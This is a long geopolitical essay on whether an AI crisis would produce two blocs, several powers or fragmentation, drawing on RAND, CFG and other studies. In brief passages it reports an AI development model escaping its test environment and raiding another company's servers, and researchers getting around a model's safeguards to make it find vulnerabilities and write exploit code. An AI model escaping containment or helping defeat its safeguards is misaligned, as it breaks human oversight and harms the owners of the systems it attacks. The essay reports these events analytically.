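The comparison with the American nuclear umbrella has a weakness too. The United States can promise to defend Japan with nuclear weapons without access to a Japanese ministry's computers. Repairing a client's software requires access to its networks, which the protector could also use to spy. Some governments might prefer a slower repair by their own engineers.

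In the fourth step, each bloc adopts its patron's technology and rules. If American engineers rebuild a port on American cloud services, the port authority will find it expensive to leave, and Washington can make further support conditional on safety tests, user checks or a ban on Chinese models. The State Department already describes its technology network, "Pax Silica", as a trusted space and says the Chinese alternative creates coercive dependence, while Beijing describes its open models as a global public good.

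Beijing's offer is attractive but gives it less control over the countries that accept it. CIGI's *Sovereignty by Download* points out that people can download Chinese open-weight models, adapt them to local languages and run them without a giant data centre. Researchers in Montreal trained a version of the Chinese model Qwen on 20 African languages. Beijing can't switch off a copy already on a server in Nairobi. It could withhold later versions, but a bloc built on downloads would still be looser than one built on cloud subscriptions. If the crisis involved misuse of an open-weight model, China might also have to stop publishing such models and lose much of its appeal.

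State pressure on companies and limits on chip exports already exist. The third and fourth steps rest mostly on analogy, because no country has yet had to choose a protector after an AI disaster.

### Managed and hostile versions

Two blocs could be enemies, or they could control AI together, with Washington and Beijing agreeing on limits and enforcing them on everyone else. The closest RAND scenario to this cooperation is "The Corked Bottle", the halt that follows a large AI malfunction. Governments sign a treaty that restricts AGI development and opens data centres to international monitors. Both powers sign, then skirt the treaty by continuing development in secret, more slowly than before. Pavel and colleagues compare this to the way nuclear-armed states restrict the spread of nuclear weapons without agreeing to give up their own.

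That story holds only if the warning comes before the technology has spread and AGI stays expensive or difficult enough that only a few actors can build it.

Ferguson, Klaassen and Schmidt also regard arms control as a way out. According to 虎嗅网, they suggest limiting models that go too far in areas such as cyberattack and biological design and setting thresholds for release, though they expect supervision to be difficult. RAND researchers quoted in a RAND newsletter think some cooperation would probably help both countries avoid bad outcomes, but say it will take deliberate diplomacy. The two governments agreed in 2026 to start talking about AI, but that is still far from joint enforcement.

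"Cold War 2" is RAND's hostile version of a two-bloc world, and it contains no crisis. Its main driver is rough parity. AI has a levelling effect that ends the United States' clear economic and military edge, so RAND counts the scenario as a gain for America's rivals. High costs keep other countries out. Each side tries and fails to deny the other research and resources. Each also tries to lock third countries into its own AGI, and tension over Taiwan and the South China Sea adds to the danger of war.

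In RAND's discussion, accidents result from the rivalry because different regulations and safety standards make catastrophic failures more likely. Using "Cold War 2" as evidence that a crisis would create two blocs therefore reverses the order of events.

The four-step mechanism could still create some of the conditions for two blocs. If Washington blamed Beijing for the port disaster, both governments would have a reason to tighten secrecy and cut off supplies, and a ban on open-weight models could remove smaller competitors, as in the malware example. But the mechanism can't create parity between the two countries, and tighter American chip controls might leave China further behind, which leads towards "The New '90s". Or the crisis could begin with the theft of a frontier model that then spreads everywhere, and neither government could stop others from using it. Two hostile blocs are likely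 only if China is close to the frontier when the crisis comes and restrictions on the rest of the world work better than restrictions on China.

### Whether two powers are safer than several

Scholars have debated since the Cold War whether a world with two dominant powers is stable. In 1964 the political scientist Kenneth Waltz defended bipolarity in *The Stability of a Bipolar World*, while Karl Deutsch and J. David Singer argued for a larger number of major powers in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability*. By stability they meant roughly that the main powers survive and avoid a large war. Neither side claimed that smaller countries would be spared war, and both Korea and Vietnam had major wars during the Cold War.

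Waltz thought two powers make fewer mistakes about each other. Each knows where the main danger comes from, and each relies mostly on its own strength, so neither has to follow a reckless ally. Germany felt in 1914 that it could not do without Austria-Hungary, whereas in 1956 the United States forced Britain and France to withdraw from Suez and the Western alliance survived. Waltz accepted that two rivals will compete everywhere and sometimes overreact, but he considered this less dangerous than miscalculation among many powers.

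Deutsch and Singer started from the number of relationships between powers. Among n powers there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so two powers have one relationship and five have ten. With more relationships, states that quarrel over one matter are more likely to need each other on another. Each power also has less attention to give each rival. If it divides its attention equally, each rival gets 1/(n − 1) of it, which is all of it with two powers and a quarter with five. Suppose, for illustration, that a government must give a rival 30 percent of its attention before a dispute can escalate to war. Two powers are always above that level, while five are below it on average. Deutsch and Singer conceded that a multipolar system may lose members over time until it is no longer multipolar.

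The Cold War is the main modern case of two superpowers, but it can't settle the argument because both had nuclear weapons. Nobody can tell how much of their caution came from the number of powers and how much from the bomb. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) borrow from the developments that steadied the nuclear rivalry. They want to deter AI-fuelled conflict partly by making the AI ecosystem more resilient. On that view, two powers have to work for stability.

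Private ownership of the technology weakens Waltz's argument in particular. He assumed that a superpower commands its own resources, yet the Pentagon could not get Anthropic to accept its terms. He also assumed that each side knows who is acting. In 2026 an OpenAI development model got out of its test environment and raided another company's servers, as the Hindustan Times piece recounts. If the servers had belonged to a Chinese bank, Beijing might have taken the raid for an American attack.

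Adding companies doesn't bring the benefits that Deutsch and Singer expected, either. Two governments and six companies form 28 pairs, but the companies' race to release products doesn't distract Washington and Beijing from each other. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and one between the superpowers. Each can speed up the other, since a firm can cite China to resist regulation and a government can cite it to demand faster work.

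A state takeover would bring the world closer to the one Waltz described, with two governments in command. It would also bring secrecy. The United States could count Soviet missile silos by satellite, but satellite images can't show what a classified model can do. Each side might therefore badly misjudge its rival's strength, even though it would know who that rival was.

### Whether the two can afford it

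Ferguson, Klaassen and Schmidt doubt that either empire will last. They argue that empires usually fall because defending their possessions exhausts them. When Britain launched HMS Dreadnought in 1906, it made its own battle fleet obsolete and gave Germany a chance to catch up. The arms race with Germany forced Britain to nearly double naval spending between 1900 and 1914, just as the government was introducing old-age pensions. They conclude that a great power can have any two of technological leadership, worldwide commitments and generous welfare, but struggles to have all three.

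American technology companies committed more than $600 billion in capital spending for 2026, much of it with borrowed money, and a preliminary Chinese plan provides for $295 billion over five years, according to Infobae's report on the essay. In 2024 the US government spent about $881 billion on interest and $874 billion on defence. On the current path, interest will be twice the defence budget by about 2036. China's local governments owe trillions of dollars off the books.

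Watt, in a reply on Substack, objects that debt is not a crushing burden for a government that borrows in its own currency. He separates financial claims from real resources. This answers the comparison of interest with defence spending well, but the trilemma less well, because an engineer who works on a data centre can't also build a frigate or a hospital.

The Federal Reserve's ability to create dollars doesn't solve the United States' energy problem, which requires more power stations. The Freedom Frequency's *America and China* reports that China has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity since 2020, while the United States has added roughly 200. It also puts US computing capacity at about seven times China's, so the United States is short of electricity and China is short of computing capacity.

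A crisis could make US public debt, which passed $40 trillion in 2026, more dangerous. James explains in *USA und China* that faster productivity growth from AI is one way for the United States to escape this debt. If a disaster led Washington to suspend the most profitable models, the expected revenue would disappear while the loans for the data centres remained. The government would also have to pay for repairs in client states just when it could least afford them. A bloc might form in the first year after a crisis and start to break up in the fifth because its patron had run short of money.

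### Countries that may not line up

In a TIME essay, *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*, Vashistha (2026) objects that the rest of the world has little say in how the two powers build, test and govern AI. This is mainly a complaint about fairness, and unfair blocs could still form. It casts doubt on the prediction if resentment makes the blocs hard to hold together. Ferguson, Klaassen and Schmidt themselves list the loss of subjects' consent among the things that bring empires down. They also describe an economy in which Congo and Indonesia supply minerals, workers in Kenya and the Philippines label data for a few dollars an hour, and the centre sells the finished product back at a markup. A government in that position might join a bloc to get emergency help after a disaster and leave when the emergency ended.

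Richer allies may refuse to choose a bloc. Segal notes that the EU, India, Japan, South Korea and the Gulf states all hope for an advantage in some part of the AI supply chain, although he doubts that full independence is realistic. Europe also has its own model of regulation, centred on rights, which the legal scholar Anu Bradford sets alongside the American and Chinese models in her 2023 book *Digital Empires*. A European government could buy American chips, run a Chinese open-weight model on them and apply European law to both. For a crisis to produce two blocs, it would have to frighten such governments enough that this combination seemed reckless.

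The two powers also need the countries they hope to lead. China has abundant electricity and a near-monopoly on rare earths but can't make the most advanced chips. The United States designs the best chips but lacks minerals and depends on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to produce them. Pavel and colleagues point out that the United States doesn't control the semiconductor supply chain alone, so it can't keep chips from China without allied help. For example, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. If the United States took over its AI companies after a disaster and then refused the Netherlands access to the best models, the Dutch government could reconsider what it lets ASML sell to China.

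## The case for several centres of power

A Dutch government that reconsidered its exports would no longer see the United States purely as a protector. If many governments came to the same view after a disaster, they would try to depend less on either superpower, and power could spread to more countries.

### How a leader could lose ground

In the port disaster described earlier, an AI system escapes from an American laboratory. Under the two-bloc argument, frightened governments turn to Washington for repairs. Under the multipolar argument, the United States suffers most because it has tied more of its economy to advanced AI than any other country. Foreign customers stop trusting American systems, and their governments build replacements, alone or together. Trade and investment then move to the countries that restored their ports first.

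The country that builds the most AI isn't the one that uses it the most, which weakens the claim about exposure. Stanford HAI puts the adoption of generative AI at 28.3 percent of the population in the United States, which ranks 24th, against 61 percent in Singapore and 64 percent in the United Arab Emirates. An accident that came through everyday use might therefore hit Singapore harder than the United States. The United States is more exposed to the escape or theft of a model, since it has more of the leading laboratories. An interruption in chip production could hurt China, the runner-up, more than the United States. *Geopolitics of AI*, from the research institute Epoch AI, puts China's exposure to shocks in the semiconductor supply chain at 2.7 times that of the United States.

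The loss of trust has better support, because buyers have begun to turn away from foreign suppliers even without a disaster. Chatham House describes governments that use public purchasing to favour domestic AI firms, and companies that are increasingly interested in buying from domestic firms too. Some buyers will accept a "sovereignty premium", which can mean a less advanced product as well as a higher price. Chatham House thinks governments might eventually fine companies for relying on foreign technology, much as they tax carbon. A disaster would give buyers a safety reason to avoid foreign suppliers, in addition to the political one.

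But customers often stay with a supplier that has failed them. In July 2024 a faulty update from the American security firm CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded flights around the world. The company later reported a customer retention rate of about 97 percent. Replacing software that runs on every machine is slow and risky, and Chatham House itself warns that newer, less tested alternatives can have security problems of their own.

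### Accidents as a normal cost

RAND's *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) makes the fullest argument that recovery can matter more than speed. It starts from the sociologist Charles Perrow's argument that some technological systems will have accidents, which he called "normal accidents", however carefully people run them.

Accidents are hard to prevent in systems with two properties. One is interactive complexity, in which failures combine in ways that no designer foresaw. For example, two failures may together start a fire and disable the fire alarm. The other is tight coupling, in which problems spread too fast for anyone to isolate the broken part. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a mistake in one department rarely brings down the rest. AI agents, which take actions on their own, work quickly and connect systems that people used to keep apart.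 Jackson therefore expects frequent AI accidents even where developers try to prevent them.

If accidents are frequent, a country's gain from AI is the gross benefit minus the harm from accidents, misuse and social disruption. Jackson describes four futures in which the gross benefits are large but the harm offsets them to different degrees.

| Jackson's future | What the incidents are like |
|---|---|
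| Significant net benefit | Mostly small and local, with little spread across borders |
| Small net benefit | Larger or more frequent, with some failures that cascade to other firms and countries |
| Small net cost | Frequent major disruption that spreads through whole sectors or nations |
| Significant net cost | Near-catastrophic damage, with countries hit repeatedly by other countries' incidents |

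Experience so far most resembles the first future, because recent incidents have done fairly little damage and have mainly hurt whoever caused them. Jackson thinks that future is probably the best case.

The "pentathlon" of the title is a set of five AI races between nations: to develop AGI, to use AI across the economy, to dominate the world market, to gain military power, and to avoid a collapse in safety standards. Jackson borrows another comparison to explain why winning the first race doesn't settle the rest. Developing advanced AI is a sprint, and using it profitably is a marathon that starts at the sprint's finish line. The winner of the sprint begins the marathon ahead, but also carries debts from development and suffers the accidents that come from being first. A runner-up can learn from those accidents and avoid repeating some of them.

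In Jackson's illustration, the runner-up gets the same technology later, with costs only 5 percent lower. That is enough for it to overtake the winner in the second future. In the third, the winner's losses grow while the runner-up makes a tiny gain.

The size of the edge matters less than how much of the benefit the accidents consume. Suppose AI yields a gross benefit of b a year, the winner's costs are c, and the runner-up starts d years later with costs of 0.95c. The runner-up's total overtakes the winner's after

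t = d × (b − 0.95c) / 0.05c

years. With a benefit of 100, costs of 97 and a delay of two years, this takes a little over three years. With costs of 40, it takes 62 years. A slightly more careful country would therefore gain little in a world of rare accidents, but it could take the lead quickly in a world where accidents cost almost as much as AI brings in.

Countries that never joined the sprint could benefit too, since they can learn from others' mistakes without paying for the development. Jackson doubts this would make one of them the sole winner. Staying out is also risky, because in the worst future, countries with no AI benefits of their own do even worse than the rest. Other countries' accidents still harm them, and they have no gains to offset the damage.

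The paper makes two other points that support the multipolar case. First, American, Chinese and European strategy documents all discuss managing AI risk, but none treats it as a source of national advantage, so a smaller country could get ahead in this area. Second, resilience helps even when nobody knows what caused a disruption. A port that can switch to manual operation keeps working whether the cause was a foreign attack, a criminal or a runaway model.

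### When the late starter overtakes

A country that develops advanced AI later can end up with a larger net gain each year than the leader if it loses much less to incidents. In an invented example, country A wins the race, gains 10 units a year and loses 4 to incidents, for a net gain of 6. Country B starts two years later with a weaker version, gains 9 a year and loses only 1, for a net gain of 8.

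| End of year | A's total | B's total |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 0 |
| 4 | 24 | 16 |
| 8 | 48 | 48 |
| 10 | 60 | 64 |

The totals are equal at the end of year 8, and B leads from then on. Small changes to the assumptions move that date a long way:

| Change to the example | When B overtakes A |
|---|---|
| None | After year 8 |
| A also spent 6 units on winning the race | After year 5 |
| B loses 2 a year instead of 1 | After year 14 |
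| A's incidents also cost B 1 a year from the start | After year 16 |
| A learns to halve its losses from the start | Never |

The last row is the biggest problem for the multipolar case, because the leader can learn too. A has the most accidents, so it has the most experience of them, and it can copy B's precautions just as B copied A's technology.

Jackson deliberately leaves out national and global catastrophes, so the argument concerns a steady run of incidents, not a single AI crisis. But the same arithmetic applies to a crisis. If A and B both gained a net 8 units a year, A would stay 16 units ahead for good. A single disaster that took more than 16 units from A and none from B would put B ahead. The loss has to exceed A's whole lead, and the harm has to stay mostly within A's borders. An AI crisis by definition does serious harm across borders, so the second condition is hard to meet.

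Even if B overtakes A in accumulated benefit, it might not become more powerful, because A is ahead for eight years and could use that time to cut off B's chips or sign up B's customers. If B is China, overtaking would only reverse the order of the two leading powers. Several centres of power would emerge only if several countries were in B's position, each able to obtain a system nearly as good as A's.

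### Sovereign AI, shared computers and Beijing's offer

Many governments are already trying to get into that position. This aim is usually called AI sovereignty, which Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2026) defines as gaining more agency over domestic AI capabilities. That is much looser than Tugendhat's standard, which requires a country to be able to build and secure advanced systems itself. A government can make progress towards HAI's standard by buying a supercomputer, keeping its citizens' data in the country or adapting somebody else's model.

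Emerging economies adopted more than half of the new national AI strategies in 2024. Europe and Central Asia had 3 state-backed AI supercomputers in 2018 and 44 in 2025. China had 85 that year, North America 41, and the rest of East Asia and the Pacific 27. Latin America, South Asia, and the Middle East and North Africa had no more than 8 each. These figures count machines regardless of size and exclude most private data centres, which is why North America ranks third.

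Hosting foreign companies' data centres is a quicker route, but it can make the host a target in other countries' wars. According to Chatham House, Iran targeted American-owned data centres in Gulf states in early 2026, partly to undermine those states' plans to build new economies on AI.

Under pooled compute, several governments pay for computers together and divide their use. The European Union does this through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, which funds supercomputers for researchers across its member states. In February 2025 the European Commission announced plans for AI "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026) puts the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025 at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, a unit based on one of Nvidia's chips. Five gigafactories, with 500,000 chips in total, would equal about 3 percent of that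 capacity if each chip matched one H100. Newer chips are faster, but world capacity has also been multiplying by about 3.3 each year.

China has the most explicit multipolar programme. Since late 2023 its leaders have called for an "equal and orderly multipolar world". In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang warned a conference in Shanghai that AI could become exclusive to a few countries and companies, and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China wanted to base in the city. President Xi Jinping promoted the plan to Asia-Pacific leaders that autumn. China presents the organisation as a way to share AI with developing countries and coordinate AI rules.

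Beijing gains from a multipolar order even if nobody else catches up, since any country that stops relying on American AI weakens China's main rival. The organisation could also become the centre of a Chinese bloc. That would depend on details such as whether members could outvote Beijing, and whether they were given the means to train their own models or only access to Chinese ones. Meanwhile, Beijing has agreed to talk about AI with Washington alone, without the countries it has promised to include.

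### Who holds the frontier in 2026

All these plans depend on whether countries other than the United States and China can reach the frontier. Judging by the latest figures, their prospects look poor.

| Measure | United States | China | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models, 2025 | 50 | 30 | South Korea 5; Canada, France, Hong Kong and the UK 1 each |
| Private AI investment, 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | – |
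| Destination of AI compute since 2022 | 72% | About 10% | About 18% |

The model counts and investment figures come from Stanford HAI, and the compute figures come from Epoch AI. The model counts are lower than the 59 and 35 that Zee News attributed to Stanford. The counts used here come from a February 2026 snapshot of an Epoch database, and Epoch keeps adding models to it. The Chinese investment figure probably understates total spending, because much of the money in China comes through government funds.

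China is close to the United States in the quality of its best models but far behind in almost everything needed to make them. Rogelberg (2026) reports in Fortune that the two countries' top models differ by 2.7 percent in Arena scores, which come from people comparing two models' answers and choosing the better one. With a gap of that size, such as 1,500 to 1,460, people would prefer the leader's answer about 56 percent of the time. The difference is small for a chatbot user, but it is weak evidence of who could run a hundred thousand agents at once.

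China is short of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the capacity of the largest American one. Smuggled chips may have made up roughly a third of China's total computing power by the end of 2025, although the estimate is very uncertain. If even China struggles to get enough chips, Brazil or Indonesia would find it much harder.

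The 18 percent outside the two leaders exceeds China's share, but it describes where chips ended up rather than who controls them. American companies probably own some of the chips in Europe, Asia and the Gulf. Epoch AI also finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and other American firms own large clusters too. Other countries also use little of their share to train leading models. A chart by the commentator Dror Poleg, updated in August 2026, attributes nearly all estimated training compute for frontier models to the United States and China. Poleg bases it on Epoch's database of notable models, so it may miss work that Epoch doesn't list.

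Ordinary industry growth is unlikely to end US dominance in computing power soon. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that in 2031 Europe will have around 5 percent of global compute, China 15 percent and the rest of the world outside the United States 11 percent. Experts disagree about whether frontier AI will spread, but those who expect it to spread are mostly counting on cheaper methods, not on a wider distribution of chips.

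### Copying is not leading

Open-weight models are the best evidence for that bet. A country can download one instead of paying to train its own. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its general capability index. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025.

The lag depends on the task. In cyber capabilities it was six to seven months in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The newsletter Interconnects puts the general gap at roughly three to seven months since early 2025, but warns that standardised tests don't show how models perform with the software people use around them. Some users may hardly notice the difference. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge the open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3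 capable of many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic rich.

Falling behind the best AI models could harm a defence ministry far more than a hospital in Nairobi, which loses little by using a system four months old. A rival that has a better model for six months can look for weaknesses that the ministry's own model cannot yet find. The same lag also leaves a follower further behind when progress speeds up. If the best models improve by 1 point a month on some scale, a follower four months behind is 4 points short, but if they improve by 3 points a month, it is 12 points short.

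Followers also depend on a leader to copy. They can use published methods, train on a leading model's answers or start from its released weights, and the leader's success shows them that the goal is reachable. The leader has to pay for the experiments that fail, but it decides what to release and when. It may keep its best system private for months, as Anthropic did with Mythos, and followers are then further behind the frontier than they appear from public tests.

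Most of the strong open-weight models are Chinese, including GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3. A country that replaces its subscription to an American model with a downloaded Chinese one doesn't become a third centre of AI development, because its next model still depends on a decision made in Beijing or Hangzhou.

A crisis that convinced forty governments to build their own AI could also lead both superpowers to stop such releases and guard their methods more closely. Those governments could then lose their cheapest way to build it. The crisis would spread power only if they already had the chips, staff and working models they needed when the restrictions arrived.

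Staff may be the easiest of these to find. Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen 89 percent since 2017, and that Switzerland and Singapore have the most AI researchers and developers per head. A disaster at an American laboratory, followed by a government takeover and secrecy rules, might persuade more researchers and developers to work elsewhere.

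### What pooling would change

The usual objection to the multipolar case is that middle powers can't compete alone, and spending figures support it. European governments committed about $3.7 billion to AI contracts between 2013 and 2024. Private investors in the United States put about that much into AI every five days in 2025. In one formal model of the AI race, the fate of middle powers depends entirely on what the superpowers do.

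Pooling chips helps countries because training a frontier model requires a minimum amount of computing power. As a hypothetical example, suppose a competitive model needs 100,000 chips for three months and five countries own 25,000 each. By combining their 125,000 chips, they could train one good model instead of five mediocre ones. However, their national machines would do little else during those months, and the five governments would have to agree on whose companies build the model, whether armies may use it and who keeps the weights.

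Pooling would create a third centre of power, but compute would still be unevenly distributed worldwide. If nine countries each held 2 percent of the world's compute, alongside America's 72 percent and China's 10 percent, the effective number of powers would be about 1.9. Merging the nine shares into one programme of 18 percent would lower that number slightly, to about 1.8, because the formula gives a higher result for nine small holders than for a single medium-sized one. The merged programme would still matter more in practice, since it would have nearly twice China's compute and none of the nine could train a frontier model alone. But it would have only a quarter of the American total, and to reach even that, the nine governments would have to take control of chips that foreign companies own.

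Middle powers might do better by pooling what the superpowers need from them. Besides TSMC's chips and ASML's machines, this includes the fast memory that AI chips require. Two of its three main producers, SK Hynix and Samsung, are South Korean. Epoch AI thinks that without foreign memory, Huawei's output could drop to around 1 percent of Nvidia's by 2028. If Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands set common conditions on their exports after a disaster, they could slow either superpower. That leverage could win them a seat at negotiations, but it wouldn't give them a frontier model. Taiwan and South Korea also depend on the United States for their defence, so they would hesitate to use it against Washington.

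Several centres of power could also emerge even if no country caught up with the United States in AI. If a crisis led governments to restrict the most advanced systems for many years, the American lead in compute would matter less, and population, industry and economic output would matter more. These are already becoming less concentrated in the West. In *Between Two Orders*, Kupchan expects the Western democracies' share of world output to fall below 40 percent by 2060, from almost 70 percent after the Cold War, and expects China, India and Indonesia to be among the four largest economies later in the century. The crisis would mainly remove an obstacle to this shift, and the restrictions would have to last for decades.

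## The case for fragmentation

A crisis might leave no government able to enforce decades-long restrictions. The international order would fragment, with no common rules and nobody able to impose them, if governments stopped believing each other's accounts of a disaster and each protected only itself. This could happen even if no country gained or lost power.

### From a disputed cause to no common rules

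Suppose instead that nobody can establish where the AI system in the port disaster came from. Different traces lead to an American laboratory, a Chinese contractor and rented servers in Brazil, and a skilled attacker could have forged any of them. Washington accuses Beijing of stealing the model and releasing it. Beijing replies that American engineers lost control of their own system. The Brazilian government suspects criminals.

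Each government then guards against whatever it believes caused the crisis. The United States blocks Chinese software, China blocks American AI services, and Brazil closes its server market to foreign customers. Other countries have to guess at the cause, so they cut any links that look dangerous, including trade in chips and network equipment.

Over the following months, governments turn their emergency measures into laws that contradict each other. American law might require every shipping line that docks in Los Angeles to share its security logs with a federal agency, while Chinese law forbids any line that docks in Shanghai from sharing its logs with foreigners. A line that serves both ports has to break one of the laws.

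Victims still need protection, so they buy it from whoever sells it. Large companies hire AI firms to defend their networks, and smaller ones may end up paying the gangs that attack them. In *Taxonomy to Regulation*, a study of AI's political risks, Arda (2024) warns that terrorist groups could also use autonomous weapons if they acquired the know-how. Such groups would be harder to pursue once police forces stopped cooperating across borders.

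Suppose a gang in one country attacks hospitals in a neighboring country. In a multipolar order with shared rules, the two countries' police forces cooperate. In an order kept by regional empires, the local great power can force the government hosting the gang to arrest its members. In a fragmented order, the hospitals can pay the gang, their government can retaliate, or both can put up with the attacks. All three orders could have the same number of strong states. The experts in CFR's survey have low expectations of common AI rules, but this supports the case for fragmentation only indirectly, since countries can disagree about AI and still extradite criminals.

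### Why the cause matters more than the damage

When the cause of a disaster is disputed, each government has several possible causes to fear and may act against all of them. Even a terrible disaster can leave governments with only one problem to fix if its cause is known.

Suppose that cutting digital links with one country costs a government c, and that another attack would cost it L. Cutting the link prevents that attack only if the country was the source. If p is the chance that it was, the cut is worth its cost when

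p × L > c

With an invented cost of 10 for each link and a loss of 50, the government cuts off any country that it thinks is more than 20 percent likely to be the source. If the loss is 150, the threshold falls to about 7 percent.

| Cost of another attack | Countries cut off if the source is known | With three equal suspects | With ten equal suspects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 150 | 1 | 3 | 10 |

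When the source of the crisis is known, or when there are three suspects, tripling the damage does not change how many countries are cut off. Going from one culprit to three suspects triples that number, and at least two of the three may be innocent. With ten suspects, the number cut off depends entirely on the damage, so uncertainty about the source matters more than damage only when there are few suspects.

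Innocent countries that lose their links have a reason to retaliate. Governments also won't all suspect the same countries, because they hold different evidence and often can't publish it without revealing how their spies got it.

An untraceable attack also weakens deterrence, which works only if attackers expect retaliation. Arda cites Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, who has warned of this problem with autonomous weapons. Treaties are vulnerable for the same reason, because a government that could break a ban on dangerous AI without anyone tracing the result to it would have less reason to comply, and so would its rivals.

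Slow attribution doesn't always lead to fragmentation. The NotPetya malware did about $10 billion in damage around the world in June 2017, and the American and British governments waited until February 2018 to blame Russia publicly. Moscow denied it. Trade and the internet carried on, probably because most victims could repair their systems and few governments expected another attack within days.

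### A cut-off without a disaster

In June 2026 the US government showed that it would cut off even its allies from American AI models on little public evidence. Anthropic released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. Three days later it received an export-control directive that barred every foreign national from using them, including its own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the directive gave no specific details of the security concern.

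The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026) traces the export-control order to a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. The workaround let the model identify certain software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how an attacker could use one. The News International's *Why did Trump just cut allied nations off from Anthropic AI?* (2026) points out that the order also applied to Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy and Japan, despite their intelligence-sharing agreements with Washington.

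This episode is good evidence that a government will cut digital links before a disaster happens, but weaker evidence that governments will adopt rival rules. Thomas Regnier, the European Commission's spokesman on technological sovereignty, said the episode showed why Europe needs more sovereignty. He also called the problem a shared challenge and asked Washington not to discriminate against partners in emergency measures.

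### "Decentralised Mayhem"

*Advanced AI*, a Centre for Future Generations study by Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025), contains a more detailed story of disorder. In the full text, "Decentralised Mayhem" is one of two endings to the scenario "The Plateau". The scenario assumes that larger models stop bringing much improvement, AI agents remain unreliable at long tasks, businesses adopt AI slowly, and investors lose patience. By early 2027, talk of an AI arms race has largely faded.

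The ending then drops the assumption about larger models. A company called FrontierAI trains a model with five times as much compute as any previous public model, and the resulting agent works reliably for long stretches. Rivals hire away FrontierAI's researchers and learn the method. Four months later OmniAI, an American company known for publishing its models' weights, releases a model of similar quality. OmniAI holds back the software that turns the model into an agent and adds protection against retraining for harmful purposes.

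Volunteers soon write their own agent software. In December 2027 a research collective breaks the protection without making the model worse, and uncensored versions spread online, where nobody can recall them. Ransomware attacks overwhelm shops, logistics networks and town governments, while false stories flood social media.

In one scenario, relations between the major powers worsen, and the leading blocs often ignore attacks on their rivals. Attackers then break into thousands of American servers and route the stolen data through many faked internet addresses. US authorities shut down the infected machines, which contains the breach but causes billions in collateral damage.

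The companies that sell closed models gain the most. From mid-2028 they sell cyber defence to small firms that have little choice but to pay, although AI companies helped create the danger by publishing unsafe models. NATO's cyber centre becomes a round-the-clock hub, and the EU's cybersecurity agency becomes a police force with emergency powers. Small businesses lose money, and many older people stop trusting digital life. Open-source developers also lose, and the European public services that had adopted open models to keep sensitive data safe probably do too.

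The story stops short of full fragmentation. The United States, the EU and China quickly pass matching laws against publishing any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but the next AI summit draws mostly Western countries. CFG sees open-weight models as both a danger and a check on concentrated power. The ban in the story keeps new weapons off the internet, but it also leaves customers with fewer suppliers.

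Özcan and colleagues never reveal who attacked the American servers, but the three governments still agree on a law because they know what kind of tool is causing the trouble. If that is realistic, governments can dispute who was responsible for a disaster and still write common rules, provided they agree on how it happened. In the port disaster they agree on neither, which makes fragmentation more likely.

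### Cooperation on small stakes, rivalry on large ones

*High vs. Low AGI* (Max, 2025) predicts partial fragmentation, which it calls "fragmented coexistence". Max divides artificial general intelligence into a "low" kind, which companies sell to the public, and a "high" kind, which states build for defence and intelligence. The terms come from the distinction in international relations between low politics, such as trade and technical standards, and high politics, which concerns national survival.

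Max's explanation is partly psychological. People think concretely about what they deal with directly and abstractly about what is distant. Engineers from rival countries working on the same safety standard can see whether it works, while a general judging a secret foreign system must rely mostly on an image of the enemy. Cooperation on commercial AI could therefore continue for years alongside an arms race in military AI, without either much affecting the other.

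Officials can try to move commercial AI into the "high" category by presenting it as a threat to national survival. Max expects this to be easier when few people have direct experience that contradicts the claim, and a government can bring that about by making research secret. A disaster with a disputed cause would help these officials, because outsiders couldn't check most of the evidence.

The June cut-off fits this account fairly well. A product on public sale became a national security matter in three days. Anthropic then argued against the controls with the kind of concrete knowledge Max has in mind. It said its own tests showed that other leading models, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. It also added a filter that, by its own figures, blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of test cases. The Commerce Department lifted the controls,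 but it is hard to tell how much the argument and the filter each contributed to that decision.

Events since 2022 have weakened Max's main historical analogy. He relies on a 2020 study of EU-Russia relations by the political scientist Tom Casier, and describes the continued energy trade during their strategic crisis as a stable equilibrium. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the EU cut Russia's share of its gas imports from about 45 percent in 2021 to about 19 percent in 2024. Max's theory can explain this change, because it allows for governments deliberately extending a conflict to trade, for example through sanctions. But the equilibrium lasted only until the next large shock, and an AI crisis would also be a large shock.

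### Companies as powers

If governments can't provide protection, technology companies might provide it on their own terms. The political scientist Ian Bremmer wrote in 2021 of a "technopolar" world, in which a handful of technology companies rival states for influence. In its ending "Silicon Blackmail", CFG considers what would happen if even governments couldn't challenge the few firms that control AI.

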